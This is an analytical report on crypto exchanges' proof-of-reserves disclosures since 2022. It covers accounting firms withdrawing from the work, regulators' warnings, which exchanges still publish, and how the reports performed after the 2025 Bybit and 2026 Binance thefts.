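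Mazars had been in the news for a week over one letter. Armanino had a longer record in crypto, having served companies in the industry since 2014. In 2020 it launched an online portal where customers of some platforms could check the status of their assets. Its clients came to include the lenders Ledn and Nexo as well as exchanges such as FTX US, according to Blockworks' *FTX, Nexo Auditor Armanino To Quit Crypto After 8 Years*. After FTX failed, a class action named Armanino alongside Bankman-Fried. Inside Public Accounting's *Armanino Getting Out of the Crypto Biz* (2022) links the lawsuit to the firm's audits, which were more thorough than its reserve reports. Armanino stopped providing both services to crypto companies, even though the reserve reports had not led to the lawsuit.

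Armanino's other clients may have mattered as much as the lawsuit. Going Concern's *Armanino’s Former Crypto Team Has Left and Formed Their Own Shop, Allegedly* quotes a Forbes passage in which a person familiar with the firm's crypto services said these clients feared its damaged reputation would cast doubt on their own audits. The claim comes from one anonymous source, but it is plausible. A manufacturer or a charity pays for an audit largely so that banks and donors will trust its accounts, and it gains nothing from sharing an auditor with FTX.

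The following week, Carlberg defended Armanino's audits of FTX US on the firm's behalf. In CryptoSlate's *Armanino defends its past FTX.US audits*, he said critics wanted the firm to have audited internal controls, but "we were never engaged" to do so. He explained that auditors must do that work for public companies but not for private ones. He also stressed that Armanino had never worked for FTX's international business, where most of the money went missing.

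Armanino sometimes found weaknesses that a reserve report would have missed. In May 2022 it warned the company behind Binance's American exchange of "significant deficiencies" and advised it to stop mixing customers' money with its own, according to Blockworks' *Auditor Armanino Said Binance Mixed Company, Client Funds in 2021*. But Armanino sent the warning to management, and it became public only when the letters were filed as evidence in the SEC's lawsuit against Binance.

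### The audit Binance promised

After Mazars left, Binance said it had approached several large firms, including the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). It told The Block that they were "currently unwilling to conduct a PoR for a private crypto company". None of the four immediately answered Blockworks' questions about this. According to PYMNTS, Zhao told CNBC that crypto's association with money laundering had deterred the firms.

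The Big Four did accept some crypto work. Deloitte audited Coinbase, and EY announced a partnership with a crypto tax company on the day that news of Mazars's pause broke. A cautious firm could accept Coinbase as a client and still refuse Binance's request. Coinbase was a listed company that gave its auditor access to its full accounts, while Binance was asking for a narrow report on a private group whose own executives had trouble naming the parent company.

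In February 2023 Leon Foong, Binance's head for the Asia-Pacific region, said that the company still planned to hire an auditor for its whole balance sheet but that "it'll take a longer time". He gave no date. According to Weiss, Foong blamed the large firms' learning curve and said they would face a lot of scrutiny if they got it wrong. The learning curve is a weak excuse given Deloitte's work for Coinbase, but Foong is probably right about the scrutiny.

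Binance does not appear to have published a group-wide audit since then. In September 2024 it hired Grant Thornton Singapore to advise on accounting policies and prepare it for "future audits of its global businesses", which Binance (2024) described as non-audit services. It also announced that companies within the group had completed 25 audits for 2023, all with clean opinions. Those audits provide some assurance about those companies, but a clean opinion on one subsidiary doesn't show whether the whole group can pay its debts, or whether a sister company can repay what it owes. Daodu (2026) pointed out in *Binance Has Replaced 98% of the Hacked Coins* that Binance still didn't disclose its earnings as of November 2026. When it published a new reserve snapshot after that autumn's theft, Binance (2026) offered customers its own zero-knowledge proof and mentioned no outside accountant.

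The Big Four have since softened their position, at least for one private company with a troubled record. KPMG issued a clean opinion on the 2025 accounts of Tether's issuing company in El Salvador, according to The Defiant's *Tether Clears First Full Audit From KPMG Without Publishing the Statements*. Tether has published neither the accounts nor the opinion, so the public can't learn much from them. But the audit makes it harder for a large exchange to argue that no major firm would accept it as a client.

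### Small job, large risk

An accounting firm presumably earns much less from agreed-upon procedures than from an audit. But customers who believe the firm did an audit will blame it as they would an auditor if the exchange fails. The disclaimers in its report may protect the firm in court, but they do little for its reputation, because few customers read them and the exchange controls the advertising.

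Armanino's 2021 revenue was $444.1 million, according to Inside Public Accounting. If $5 million of that had come from reserve reports, a hypothetical figure, losing slightly more than 1% of its other business would have offset that income, even before legal fees. Larger firms had more business to lose, which helps explain why they were the hardest to hire.

The reports didn't reliably please clients either. Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Spurn Crypto After FTX, Misleading Reserve Estimates* (2023) observes that they failed to reassure customers and gave auditors' critics more to criticize. Heavy withdrawals from Binance that December began within a week of Mazars's letter, whether or not the letter caused them.

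Accounting firms still reported on the reserves of some stablecoin issuers. Blockworks noted that Circle, which issues USDC, was publishing monthly reports with Grant Thornton, and that Tether had hired BDO Italia in August 2022. Stablecoin reports are easier to produce because anyone can count the tokens on the blockchain, so the accountant doesn't have to rely on a private database for the amount owed, and confirming bank deposits and bonds is ordinary accounting work. For an exchange, the accountant has to establish the amount owed from the exchange's own records, which was the least convincing part of Mazars's report.

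### The warnings from Washington

Mazars and Armanino had already stopped issuing reserve reports when American officials criticized such reports in 2023, so the criticism did not drive them out. The officials' warnings do help explain why other firms didn't rush to replace them.

In January 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden wrote to the PCAOB, asking whether some accounting firms were acting as "crypto industry cheerleaders". They wanted the PCAOB to take action against registered firms that did proof-of-reserves work. They argued that its standards applied to any audit by a registered firm, even one of a private client, according to DLA Piper's *PCAOB staff warns investors (and auditors) about proof of crypto reserve reports* (2023).

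The board's staff responded by warning investors rather than acting against firms. The PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023), issued on March 8, said that reserve reports were outside the board's authority and gave no "meaningful assurance". The table compares its main points with Mazars's letter.

| The staff's warning | Mazars's report on Binance |
|---|---|
| The steps probably don't cover liabilities | Covered bitcoins owed to customers, but no other debts |
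| They probably don't cover customers' legal rights to the coins | Not covered |
| The exchange may have borrowed the coins | No step looked for loans to Binance |
| The exchange may lend or use the coins afterwards | The letter came out 15 days after the snapshot |
| The report gives no assurance about internal controls or governance | None given |
| Management decides whether and how to publish the results | The report vanished from both websites within days |
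| Some providers are not accountants | Mazars was an accounting firm |
| Reports offering some assurance follow no uniform standard | Mazars offered no assurance |

Most of the warnings apply, but the first is too sweeping. Kraken and Binance had both published what they owed in at least some coins, though the amounts came from their own records.

The SEC's chief accountant, Paul Munter, went further on July 27 in *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto “Assurance” Work*. He told firms that they could be liable for fraud over misleading descriptions of their work, including descriptions by their clients. A firm could also be liable if it knowingly or recklessly gave substantial help to a client's fraud. He suggested contracts that limit how a client may describe the work. If a client misled the public anyway, he said, the firm should consider a "noisy withdrawal", in which it publicly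 dissociates itself from the client and, if that isn't enough, informs the SEC.

Munter also warned that a firm that did limited work for an exchange might not count as independent if it later wanted to become the exchange's auditor. The SEC could suspend a firm from practising before it for violating the fraud or independence rules, possibly after a single case of highly unreasonable conduct. The statement itself had no legal force, but it gave large firms another reason to refuse, because a small engagement now could jeopardise a more valuable one later as auditor of an exchange such as Binance or Kraken.

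Soon afterwards, SEC staff issued an investor bulletin that repeated Munter's concerns (Atwood, 2023). The staff objected to companies that marketed reserve reports as equal to audits, or even as more "precise". They listed some red flags, such as calling the work a "GAAP audit", a reference to American accounting rules, or boasting of "successful" audits.

SEC commissioner Hester Peirce disagreed with Munter's approach. She agreed that exchanges and accountants should be clear about what a proof of reserves covers, but asked why the agency would discourage good-faith efforts at transparency, according to CryptoSlate's *SEC commissioner Hester Peirce calls watchdog’s public accounting warning into question* (2023). Munter did not tell firms to stop, and his advice on contracts would have made the reports more honest. But if the risk drives careful firms away first, exchanges will turn to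 less careful ones or check their own reserves.

Mike Shaub, who teaches accounting ethics at Texas A&M University, had a more practical objection, Newsio reported. Auditors owe their clients confidentiality, which makes it hard to denounce one in public. When Mazars withdrew, it said the public was misunderstanding the reports, but it paused work for all its crypto clients at once and took down the letter that would have corrected the misunderstanding.

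### Who does the checking now

Kraken's spokesperson told CoinDesk that the exchange was "understandably disappointed" by Armanino's decision but remained committed to "proof-of-reserves audits". Regulators soon objected to the word "audit". Binance acknowledged to Blockworks that an independent firm could provide "additional validation", but in the meantime it would rely on Merkle proofs, which its own staff could produce. OKX had never used an accountant, so it did not need to find a replacement.

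Some of Armanino's crypto staff founded a new accounting firm, The Network Firm, which took over Armanino's live reserve-reporting service. Archblock, which supports the stablecoin TrueUSD, planned to keep using the service. Its finance chief, Alex de Lorraine, told CoinDesk that he had been "very surprised" by Armanino's exit but that the new firm's partners had long experience in the industry. The move separated the team from the clients who had worried about Armanino's reputation. But the new firm probably depended much more on crypto companies for its income, and so had more to lose by upsetting one.

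Exchanges can also use security firms such as Hacken, which may well be better than accountants at testing whether an exchange controls its keys or has built its Merkle tree properly. But these firms are not bound by the independence rules for auditors, and only registered accounting firms can perform the audits that the SEC requires of listed companies. This may matter less to customers than it seems, because Mazars, an accounting firm, also had no independence requirements to meet when it reported on Binance.

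## Did the practice fade?

Nine exchanges promised Merkle-tree proofs of reserves within about a day of FTX halting withdrawals, and seven of them were still publishing reserve reports in 2026. The common account that the practice faded once the panic had passed and the accountants had left is therefore wrong for most of these exchanges. Of the other two, Deribit published for almost four years and then stopped, and Poloniex may never have published a proof at all. The clearest lapse is at Crypto.com, which joined them a few days later, issued one report in December 2022 and has issued none for its whole platform since.

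### The record since 2022

The table draws on the exchanges' own announcements and two outside comparisons. CryptoQuant's *Annual Exchange Leader Report* (2026) scores exchanges on how openly they report their reserves. Spark's *Crypto Exchange Proof of Reserves Tracker* lists 16 exchanges as of August 2026. Spark promotes software for people who keep their own coins, so it gains when customers distrust exchanges. A dash in the table means no reliable information.

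| Exchange | First report | Latest known report | Frequency | Who checks it | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OKX | Nov 2022 | July 2026 (45th) | Monthly | Hacken | 22 coins in 2025 |
| Bybit | Dec 2022 | Nov 2026 (41st) | Monthly | Hacken | 40 coins in 2024 |
| Binance | Nov 2022 | Nov 2026 | Monthly | Binance itself | 24 assets in Feb 2023, 10 coins in Nov 2026 |
| Bitget | Dec 2022 | Sept 2026 | Monthly | Bitget itself | 19 coins |
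| KuCoin | Dec 2022 | Feb 2026 | Monthly | Hacken | – |
| MEXC | – | Oct 2026 | Monthly | Hacken | At least 4 coins |
| Kraken | 2014, resumed 2022 | Snapshot of Dec 31, 2025 | Quarterly | The Network Firm | At least 7 coins |
| Gate.io | By late 2022 | Active in Aug 2026 | "Regular" | – | – |
| HTX (formerly Huobi) | – | Active in Aug 2026 | Monthly | HTX itself | – |
| Deribit | 2022 | Ended Sept 1, 2026 | Daily | Deribit itself | – |
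| Crypto.com | Dec 2022 | Dec 2022 | Once | Mazars | Platform-wide |
| Coinbase | None | None | – | Deloitte audits its accounts | – |

The exchanges' counts of their own reports are mostly consistent with monthly publication. OKX announced its 12th report in October 2023, and OKX (2025) announced its 28th in February 2025. Both match a schedule of one report a month from November 2022, which would also produce 45 by July 2026, the figure Wise gives. Bitget's count of 42 months by June 2026 also fits its start in December 2022.

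Bybit published more slowly at first, averaging about one report every two months until its 11th in June 2024, which it said covered 40 coins (Bybit, 2024). It announced its 41st on November 3, 2026 (Bybit, 2026), an average of roughly one a month since June 2024. Report numbers rose from 31 to 36 between the snapshots of February 26 and May 27, 2026, so Bybit either published extra reports that spring or changed how it counted them.

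Kraken stopped publishing proof-of-reserves reports for most of eight years, although it wrote of its December 2025 report that it had pioneered the method in 2014 "and we haven't stopped". The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Proof-of-Reserves Audit Shows Kraken Holds $19B in BTC and ETH* describes Armanino's review as only the second independent one since 2014. Kraken's recent reports are fairly thorough, though. In March 2025 it held 192,091 bitcoins and owed customers 167,189, a reserve ratio of 114.9%. The total owed included margin and futures accounts, as well as staked coins, which customers lock up to help run a blockchain in return for rewards.

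No official body counts how many exchanges publish proof of reserves. Spark counted active programmes at 12 of the 16 exchanges it covered in August 2026. Deribit was about to end its programme, and Coinbase, Gemini and Bitstamp published none. But Spark lists Crypto.com as a regular publisher that Hacken checks, which Wise's reporting contradicts. Removing Crypto.com leaves 11. These are mostly large exchanges, and Spark notes that many smaller and regional ones publish no reserve data.

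Poloniex is on neither Carter's list nor Spark's table, so it is the exchange most likely never to have kept its promise, although both lists have gaps. BingX, which announced the first of the Mazars reports, is also missing from Spark's table and may have stopped reporting.

Dollar totals are a poor substitute for a count of the exchanges that disclose reserves. CoinMarketCap's *June Exchange Monthly Report* (2026) lists $192.6 billion in reserves across 11 exchanges. The total was $240.2 billion by October 1, but CoinMarketCap's *Crypto Exchange Monthly Report* (2026) attributes most of the rise to higher coin prices.

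### Errors in the announcements

Nearly all these reserve figures start as an exchange's own claims, and some press releases contain errors that make reserves look too small to cover customers' balances. In a news aggregator's copy of its March 2026 release, Bybit (2026) claimed a reserve ratio of 104% for the stablecoin tether, but the same sentence put customers' balances at 6.12 billion and Bybit's holdings at 5.87 billion, a ratio of 96%. Somebody probably swapped the two amounts, since dividing the larger by the smaller gives 104%. A month later Bitget announced "reserve ratios" of 33% for bitcoin and 4% for USDC. Those must be surpluses above 100%, since the release also gives an average ratio of 130%.

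Journalists also make mistakes when reporting these disclosures. In 2023, City AM's *OKX publishes proof of reserve results, and reveals $11.3 billion Bitcoin balance* greatly overstated OKX's bitcoin holdings. The next month, OKX valued its bitcoin, ether and tether combined at $10.4 billion.

Correct figures can mislead too. MEXC (2026) reported in April that it held 12,696 bitcoins and owed customers 4,306, a ratio of 295%. The extra 8,390 coins, worth roughly $600 million, may be the company's own money, but borrowed coins would raise the ratio just as much. MEXC's ratio is therefore not clearly better than the 108% that Bybit (2026) reported for bitcoin in June.

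### Crypto.com's single report

When Crypto.com published its Mazars report on December 9, 2022, Marszalek called it "an important step" towards restoring trust. Mazars suspended its crypto work a week later. Wise found that almost four years on, Crypto.com's reserves page still described Mazars as its partner in adding more tokens and networks to "subsequent verifications". The page also still told customers that the company fully backed all their assets.

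Wise wrote about the lapse after Alex Thorn of Galaxy, a crypto finance company, pointed it out on social media on November 29, 2026. Crypto.com had not answered Wise's questions when the article appeared. The company does publish ongoing figures for CDCBTC, a token that represents bitcoin, but they don't show whether Crypto.com holds the coins shown in ordinary customers' accounts.

None of this is evidence that coins are missing. But a customer who misses the date on the page could easily believe that an accounting firm is still checking the reserves. An exchange would have misled people less if it had withdrawn its old report and admitted that it had no new one.

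### Binance checks itself

Binance lost Mazars at the same time and turned to cryptographic proofs instead. In February 2023 it became the first centralized exchange to use zk-SNARKs in its reserve reports, working with Polyhedra Network, according to Spark's *Crypto Proof of Reserves*. It has since published more than 40 reports. The code is public, and each proof shows that no account has debts worth more than its coins.

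This fixed a weakness in the Mazars report, which had compared only the totals of collateral and debts. A large unsecured debt would now make the proof fail, as long as Binance included the account and valued its collateral sensibly.

Self-publishing is also faster. Mazars's letter came out 15 days after its snapshot, while Binance completed its proof for October 31, 2026 on November 2, according to NewsBTC's *Binance Publishes New Proof-of-Reserves Snapshot Following October Attack* (2026).

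Binance's proof of reserves lost its only outside participant, so nobody independent now sees the data Binance enters into the calculation. CryptoQuant gave Binance 75.2 out of 100 for transparency, a B, because no outside firm attests to its whole balance sheet.

Spark's tracker gives a harsher assessment, listing Binance's reports as excluding liabilities. That seems wrong, because the same page describes how Binance's proof adds up customers' balances, which are liabilities. The reports do exclude debts to anyone other than customers, but so do the other reports in the table.

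### Coinbase's alternative

Coinbase has never adopted proof-of-reserves disclosures. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, argues that Deloitte's annual audit and the company's quarterly SEC filings give stronger assurance than snapshots of reserves. According to Spark, the auditors pick cold-storage addresses at random and require Coinbase to prove ownership by signing with the matching private keys.

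Armstrong is right about most of what a customer needs to know, because an audit covers the loans and bank balances that a typical reserve report leaves out. The main drawbacks of an audit are that customers can't use it to check whether Coinbase has recorded their own balances correctly, and that only the annual accounts get a full audit.

Coinbase also objects that publishing wallet addresses would compromise the privacy of institutional clients. This is a good argument against wallet lists but a weaker one against proofs of reserves in general. Provisions showed in 2015 that an exchange can prove its assets without revealing which addresses are its own. Coinbase could also let customers verify their balances without publishing any addresses.

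Two rankings from 2026 rated Coinbase very differently because they measured different things. CryptoQuant gave it 44.3 out of 100, in its lowest tier, because the exchange did not let outsiders check its wallets or let customers check their balances. CoinDesk Data's *Exchange Benchmark* (2026), which rates exchanges' overall risk, placed Coinbase second.

Customers' behaviour doesn't settle the question. CoinGecko's *Spot CEX Report 2026* (2026) found that Coinbase still held more than 800,000 bitcoins, the most of any exchange, compared with 669,000 at Binance. But Coinbase's bitcoin reserves had fallen by 20% since early 2024 and its ether reserves by 41%, while the value of reserves at Bitget and MEXC had more than tripled. CoinGecko points to volatile prices and increased regulation, and MEXC attracted traders by charging no fees, so these changes shouldn't be credited to reserve reports.

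### What did decline

Accounting firms have largely stopped doing this work. In 2022 Mazars and Armanino prepared reports for six exchanges. By 2026 Kraken was the only exchange in the table whose reserve reports clearly came from an accounting firm. Hacken, the security firm, checked the reports of OKX, Bybit, KuCoin and MEXC, while Binance, Bitget and HTX checked their own. Mazars's American affiliate has returned to crypto, but only for stablecoins.

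Exchanges have been least likely to keep their pledges of full audits. Binance has not published the group-wide audit it promised. Crypto.com said in November 2022 that it would undergo an audit, but only a narrower report by Mazars followed. Huobi, now called HTX, promised an audited report that same week but now publishes unaudited figures.

Press attention has probably declined too, although nobody seems to have measured it. In November 2022, news outlets reported individual wallet lists within hours. Now much of the coverage of the monthly reports is text that news sites reprint from the exchanges. Less attention from journalists can make the practice look as if it has ended.

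### Why some exchanges stopped

Crypto.com has gone four years without another report. Losing Mazars was a good reason to miss the next one, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. KuCoin also lost Mazars and now uses Hacken, and Kraken replaced Armanino with The Network Firm. Even an exchange that no outside firm would work with could have published its own proof, as Binance did.

Crypto.com stopped near the bottom of the market, so recovering prices don't explain the lapse either. They may help explain why it never resumed, because customers whose coins are gaining value have less reason to worry about who holds them. According to CoinGecko, the value of reserves at the 12 largest exchanges rose from $152.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $225.4 billion in February 2026.

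The lack of any penalty looks more important. Crypto.com was still among the largest exchanges for spot trading, the direct buying and selling of coins, in CryptoQuant's 2025 figures. In May 2026, more than three years after Crypto.com's only proof-of-reserves report, CoinDesk Data gave the exchange a score of 86.22, enough for an AA rating. Of the six exchanges with that rating, Crypto.com, Coinbase and top-ranked Bitstamp had no current proof of reserves. The benchmark covers many other risks, so those ratings may be fair, but they show that an exchange can earn a top rating without proving its reserves.

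Deribit stopped for a different reason. *Coinbase Builds Unified Global Derivatives Platform* (Basar, 2026) reports that Coinbase completed its purchase of Deribit in August 2025. Deribit then moved 90% of clients' assets into Coinbase's custody, according to Spark. It closed its proof-of-reserves page on September 1, 2026, explaining that the page no longer suited the new wallet arrangement. Customers can now rely on Coinbase's audited accounts, but they can no longer look up their own entries in a list of what Deribit owes. Deribit announced the change in advance and gave a reason, neither of which Crypto.com appears to have done.

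In May 2025 Michael Saylor, executive chairman of Strategy, the largest corporate holder of bitcoin, called publishing proofs of reserves a bad idea. He argued that revealing wallets makes companies, custodians and investors less safe, and that the proofs leave out liabilities anyway. The security argument is a reasonable one against publishing addresses, but it doesn't explain Crypto.com's silence. Crypto.com had already put its wallets on a public dashboard in 2022, and its reserves page still promises further reports.

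### Why most carried on

The unravelling model from the account of November 2022 suggests that most exchanges would have stopped publishing proofs once customers became less worried. If a proof still cost $300,000, the reserve ratio above which publishing is profitable would rise from 12% back to 120%, and no exchange would publish.

But the cost can fall as well. If automation brings the cost c down to $30,000, while the value b of each percentage point is back at $5,000, the threshold 2c/b is

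2 × 30,000 / 5,000 = 12%

and nearly every exchange still publishes. The figures are invented, and exchanges don't disclose what their reports cost. But most of the expense probably comes at the start, when an exchange has to organise its wallets and write software that can extract every customer's balance. After that, each report is largely a matter of running the same program again. BitMEX publishes every two weeks, and an exchange called Backpack publishes daily, which would hardly be practical if staff had to prepare every report by hand.

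A report that costs little to produce can also serve as inexpensive advertising. OKX called its reports "industry-best" in 2023 and ran polls about how much people valued them. KuCoin (2026) paid for an article announcing that CryptoQuant had given it the highest transparency score, 96.7. *Bitget Boosts Proof of Reserves To 19 Crypto Assets* (Mehta, 2026) treated Bitget's wider coverage that September as news in itself. In April Bitget's chief executive, Gracy Chen, had said that "transparency cannot be reactive", although Bitget had started its own reports in reaction to FTX.

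Exchanges have a marketing reason to report on schedule, because they can advertise an unbroken run and rivals can point out a missed report. CryptoQuant's score adds to this by counting how often an exchange reports, whether it reports on time and how recent its latest report is. Kraken lost points to KuCoin and Bybit because it reports quarterly, even though it uses an accounting firm. The score therefore encourages frequent reports more strongly than thorough ones. A monthly report that leaves out bank accounts and loans can outscore a quarterly report with the same gaps, and neither exchange would gain points by including them.

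Such comparisons seem to matter most to exchanges that have no audited accounts to offer instead. Coinbase, Gemini and Bitstamp have Big Four auditors and don't publish proofs. OKX, Bybit, KuCoin and Bitget are private companies, and a reserve report may be the best evidence they give a cautious customer. Legal disclosure requirements may affect whether exchanges publish proofs, but they don't explain the voluntary monthly reports that began in 2022.

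Block, the listed payments company behind Square and Cash App, is an exception to this pattern because it has audited accounts and also publishes a proof of reserves. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 showed 28,355 bitcoins, of which 19,357 belonged to customers, according to *Jack Dorsey's Block reveals $2.2 billion in bitcoin holdings in Q1* (2026), from The Block, an unrelated news site. Coinbase could presumably do the same, but it has remained the largest holder of bitcoin among exchanges without doing so.

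## How did the disclosures perform when Bybit and Binance were robbed?

Thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit in February 2025 and about $6.3 billion from Binance on October 29, 2026. Both exchanges had published reserve reports for years. After the thefts, each promised to bear the loss itself, replaced the coins and published a new report. Both kept operating while customers withdrew billions of dollars.

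The earlier reports could not have warned of either theft. A proof of reserves shows that an exchange has the keys to its coins, but neither theft seems to have required stealing a key. At Bybit, the staff who approved a routine transfer saw a normal transaction on their screens but signed one that gave the attackers control of the wallet. At Binance, the attacker may have got in through an engineer's laptop and submitted withdrawals from inside the company's systems, according to Binance's *Security Incident Update* of October 30. Binance had found no evidence of a leaked key.

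*Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens* (Smith, 2026) links the Binance theft to malicious authorizations under EIP-7702, an Ethereum feature that lets the holder of an address's key authorize code to act for that address. An exchange could still use the key to sign a message claiming the address as its own, even though someone else's code could empty it.

### Bybit borrows ether

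Bybit lost around 400,000 ether on February 21, 2025, along with other tokens tied to ether's price. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers. Within hours, Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, told customers that the exchange was solvent and could cover the loss even if it recovered nothing. Bybit kept withdrawals open, and customers took out more than $4 billion.

Bybit bought and borrowed ether to fill the gap quickly. The blockchain tracker Lookonchain estimated that about 447,000 ether had reached Bybit by February 24 through purchases, loans and large deposits. Bitget lent 40,000 of it. The gap shrank by less than the estimated total, because the deposits also added to what Bybit owed.

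Hacken, the security firm that checks Bybit's reports, published a new one on February 24, three days after the theft. It compared Bybit's wallets with customers' balances in the main coins, including ether, and found more than 100% backing for each. This gave customers an outside firm's assurance that Bybit had replaced the missing ether.

The report could not show how replacing the stolen ether had affected Bybit's finances. Suppose an exchange owes customers 500 ether and holds 500, and thieves take 400. Its reserve ratio falls from 100% to 20%. The exchange then buys 200 ether with its own money and borrows the other 200, which returns the ratio to 100%. A report on customers' coins would look the same as it did before the theft, even though the exchange now has less money and owes lenders 200 ether.

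Bybit's later record is better evidence that it could afford the loss. It repaid Bitget within days and kept paying withdrawals. Bybit (2025) announced a report for October 22, eight months after the theft, in which Hacken found reserve ratios above 100% for all key coins and 110% for tether. An exchange that had survived February only by borrowing would have had to keep renewing its loans for months by then.

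### Binance freezes withdrawals

Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals instead of paying customers through the crisis. The table uses Universal Time where an hour is given.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Oct 28 | Binance's reserve figures put its assets at $171 billion |
| Oct 29 | Thieves drain its hot wallets |
| Oct 30 | Binance announces the suspension and pledges to cover all losses |
| Oct 31, 00:00 | Binance takes a snapshot of ten coins |
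| Nov 1, 06:00 | Withdrawals start to reopen |
| Nov 2 | Binance completes the cryptographic proof for the ten coins |
| Nov 4 | Planned date for a wider snapshot |
| Nov 12 | Binance announces that it has replaced all the stolen coins |
| Nov 13 | Customers still can't check their balances against the latest snapshot |
| Nov 27 | News reports say the withdrawal freeze is over and the recovery complete |

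Binance's suspension of withdrawals appears to have lasted longer than the roughly 45 hours given in International Business Times' *Binance Customers Are Pulling Billions After a Record Crypto Hack* (2026). Binance posted its notice of the suspension at 02:23 on October 30, so if that time is also Universal Time, customers waited at least 51 hours. Many waited much longer because Binance reopened withdrawals coin by coin, with a target date of November 13 for six coins, including litecoin.

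The first estimates of the damage came from outsiders reading the blockchain. On the evening of the theft, *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance* (White, 2026) estimated that the attacker had taken up to $5.5 billion in coins that were easy to sell. The issuers of the stablecoins tether and USDC had already frozen about $2.4 billion of that. White thought the attacker still controlled between $1.5 billion and $3 billion, depending on whether a tracking firm had correctly attributed $1.4 billion in bitcoin to the theft.

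### A snapshot of the coins already replaced

In its notice, Binance promised an updated proof of reserves "once the remediation is complete", but it took the snapshot before then. By its own count, it had replaced about 80% of the stolen assets by October 30, 90% by October 31 and 95% by November 1. The snapshot covered only ten coins, including bitcoin, ether and tether, all of which Binance described as fully backed. The 10% still missing on October 31 consisted entirely of other coins, which were harder to buy in large amounts.

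So the snapshot left out the coins that Binance knew it was short of, as Binance openly said. It told customers who held bitcoin something useful, but those who held one of the omitted coins had only the company's promise. In *바이낸스, 영지식 준비금 증명 범위 넓힌다…지금 이용자가 대조 가능한 토큰은 10개가 전부*, an article on a Korean news site, 채 (2026) pointed out that Binance claimed only that the restored part of its pledge was now open to public checking.

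Other critics on social media claimed that the theft was an inside job and that the timing of the proof could hide the true size of the loss, according to Whale Alert's *Binance faces inside-job allegations as it delays proof-of-reserves report* (2026). Binance and forensic firms replied that the evidence pointed to an outside attacker, probably linked to North Korea, and the FBI also blamed a North Korean group.

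The delay has an innocent explanation. Binance needs 40 to 50 hours of computing to generate a proof, so one for midnight on October 31 could not have been ready before the afternoon of November 1. The complaint about the snapshot's timing is stronger, because a snapshot taken a day earlier, before Binance had replaced the coins, might have shown how large the gap was in each coin. The one Binance took could show only that the gap in ten of them had closed. However, a much larger theft would have been difficult to hide, since the stolen coins were moving on public blockchains and several firms were tracing them.

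Some coverage misread the snapshot. Whale Alert's *Binance proof-of-reserves shows USDT holdings down 7.95%* (2026) reports that customers' tether balances had fallen by that much, to 29.48 billion. This reduced what Binance owed, so it didn't create a shortfall in the reserves. The rush to withdraw after the theft can't have caused the drop, because withdrawals were still frozen when the snapshot was taken. Customers had probably withdrawn tether earlier in the month or exchanged it for other coins.

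### Where the $6.3 billion came from

Binance said it had set aside more than $6.34 billion of company funds to cover the loss. It said the money came from its corporate treasury, part of a fund that protects futures traders, and part of the Secure Asset Fund for Users (SAFU), an emergency fund it had built up from trading fees since 2018.

Outsiders could check SAFU, which held its bitcoins at a published address. It started with about 15,000, and on October 31 Binance moved 7,499 of them, worth about $580 million. The futures fund was worth around $1.3 billion before the theft, according to White's figure for Binance's insurance fund. Binance says it used only the excess above the required level, but even if it had emptied that fund, both funds together would have supplied less than $1.9 billion. More than $4 billion must therefore have come from the treasury, unless Binance bought the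 missing coins at much lower prices.

No outsider could check the treasury in the same way. It might have held years of profits, or Binance might have borrowed against other assets. There is no evidence that Binance borrowed, but the proof of reserves would have been the same if it had.

On the night of the theft, the founder of the data site DefiLlama argued on Twitter that Binance would easily cover the loss because the loss was a tiny share of the $144 billion in its custody. Changpeng Zhao replied that the loss might be a bit higher, "but will cover". Most of that $144 billion belonged to customers, so to judge whether Binance could pay, the loss has to be compared with Binance's own capital, a figure the company does not publish.

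White was more sceptical, warning that Binance would have to draw on its own balance sheet, perhaps for billions of dollars, or leave customers short. Binance did draw on its balance sheet. White also asked why Zhao was making promises for a company he was barred from running. Zhao had written that he no longer managed Binance and was speaking as a shareholder, which describes his position fairly but weakens the promise. Binance made its own pledge a few hours later.

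### A ratio that hides lost capital

In early 2026, Binance changed how it calculates its reserve ratios, making them even less informative about its capital. TradeInformer's *Binance updates Proof of Reserves policy in “commitment to transparency”* reports that Binance now includes its own assets in the account balances used in the calculation. Binance said that leaving them out had inflated the ratio.

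Suppose an exchange holds 1,000 bitcoins for its customers and 100 of its own. Thieves steal 60, and the exchange covers the loss from its own coins.

| | Before the theft | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoins held | 1,100 | 1,040 |
| Customers' balances | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The exchange's own balance | 100 | 40 |
| Ratio, old method | 110% | 104% |
| Ratio, new method | 100% | 100% |

The old method shows that the exchange's surplus has shrunk by more than half, while the new method shows no change. Customers need to know the size of that surplus after a theft, although Binance was right that the old ratio could mislead people into taking the surplus as a promise to customers when the company could withdraw it at any time.

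### The November snapshots

Binance had planned a second snapshot for November 4 that would cover more coins. Yi He, its co-chief executive, warned that the proof would again take 40 to 50 hours, and that including more coins would make it take longer.

On November 12, Binance announced that it had replaced all the stolen funds and published another snapshot. Basis Desk's *Binance Covers $6.3B Exploit, Awaits ZK Reserves Proof* (2026) gives the reserve ratios shown on Binance's page the next day: 100.05% for bitcoin, 100.02% for ether and 104.34% for tether. Yi He shared the announcement with the caption "100%". Customers could read the totals but could not yet check that their own balances were included, and Binance gave no exact date for the proof that would let them. Until then, they were in the same position as readers of a wallet list in November 2022, except that the snapshot also stated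 what Binance owed.

The tether figure included about 307 million coins that outside custodians held for Binance. Without those coins, the ratio would still have been about 103%, enough to cover customers' tether. Including them meant customers had to take another company's word.

The same figures suggest that customers had kept leaving. Binance held about 1.06 billion more tether than it owed. If that surplus was 4.34% of what it owed, customers' balances came to about 24.4 billion. That is a large drop from the October 31 snapshot, about 5 billion or 17%, though customers may have exchanged some of their tether for other coins, and Binance may have defined the two totals slightly differently.

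On November 27, *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (Cabral, 2026) reported Binance's guarantee that customers' assets were "fully backed and accounted for". Binance had promised to restore its emergency fund, SAFU, to about $1 billion. But on December 3, *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* (Brooks, 2026) found that the fund held about $500 million and that Binance had set no date for refilling it.

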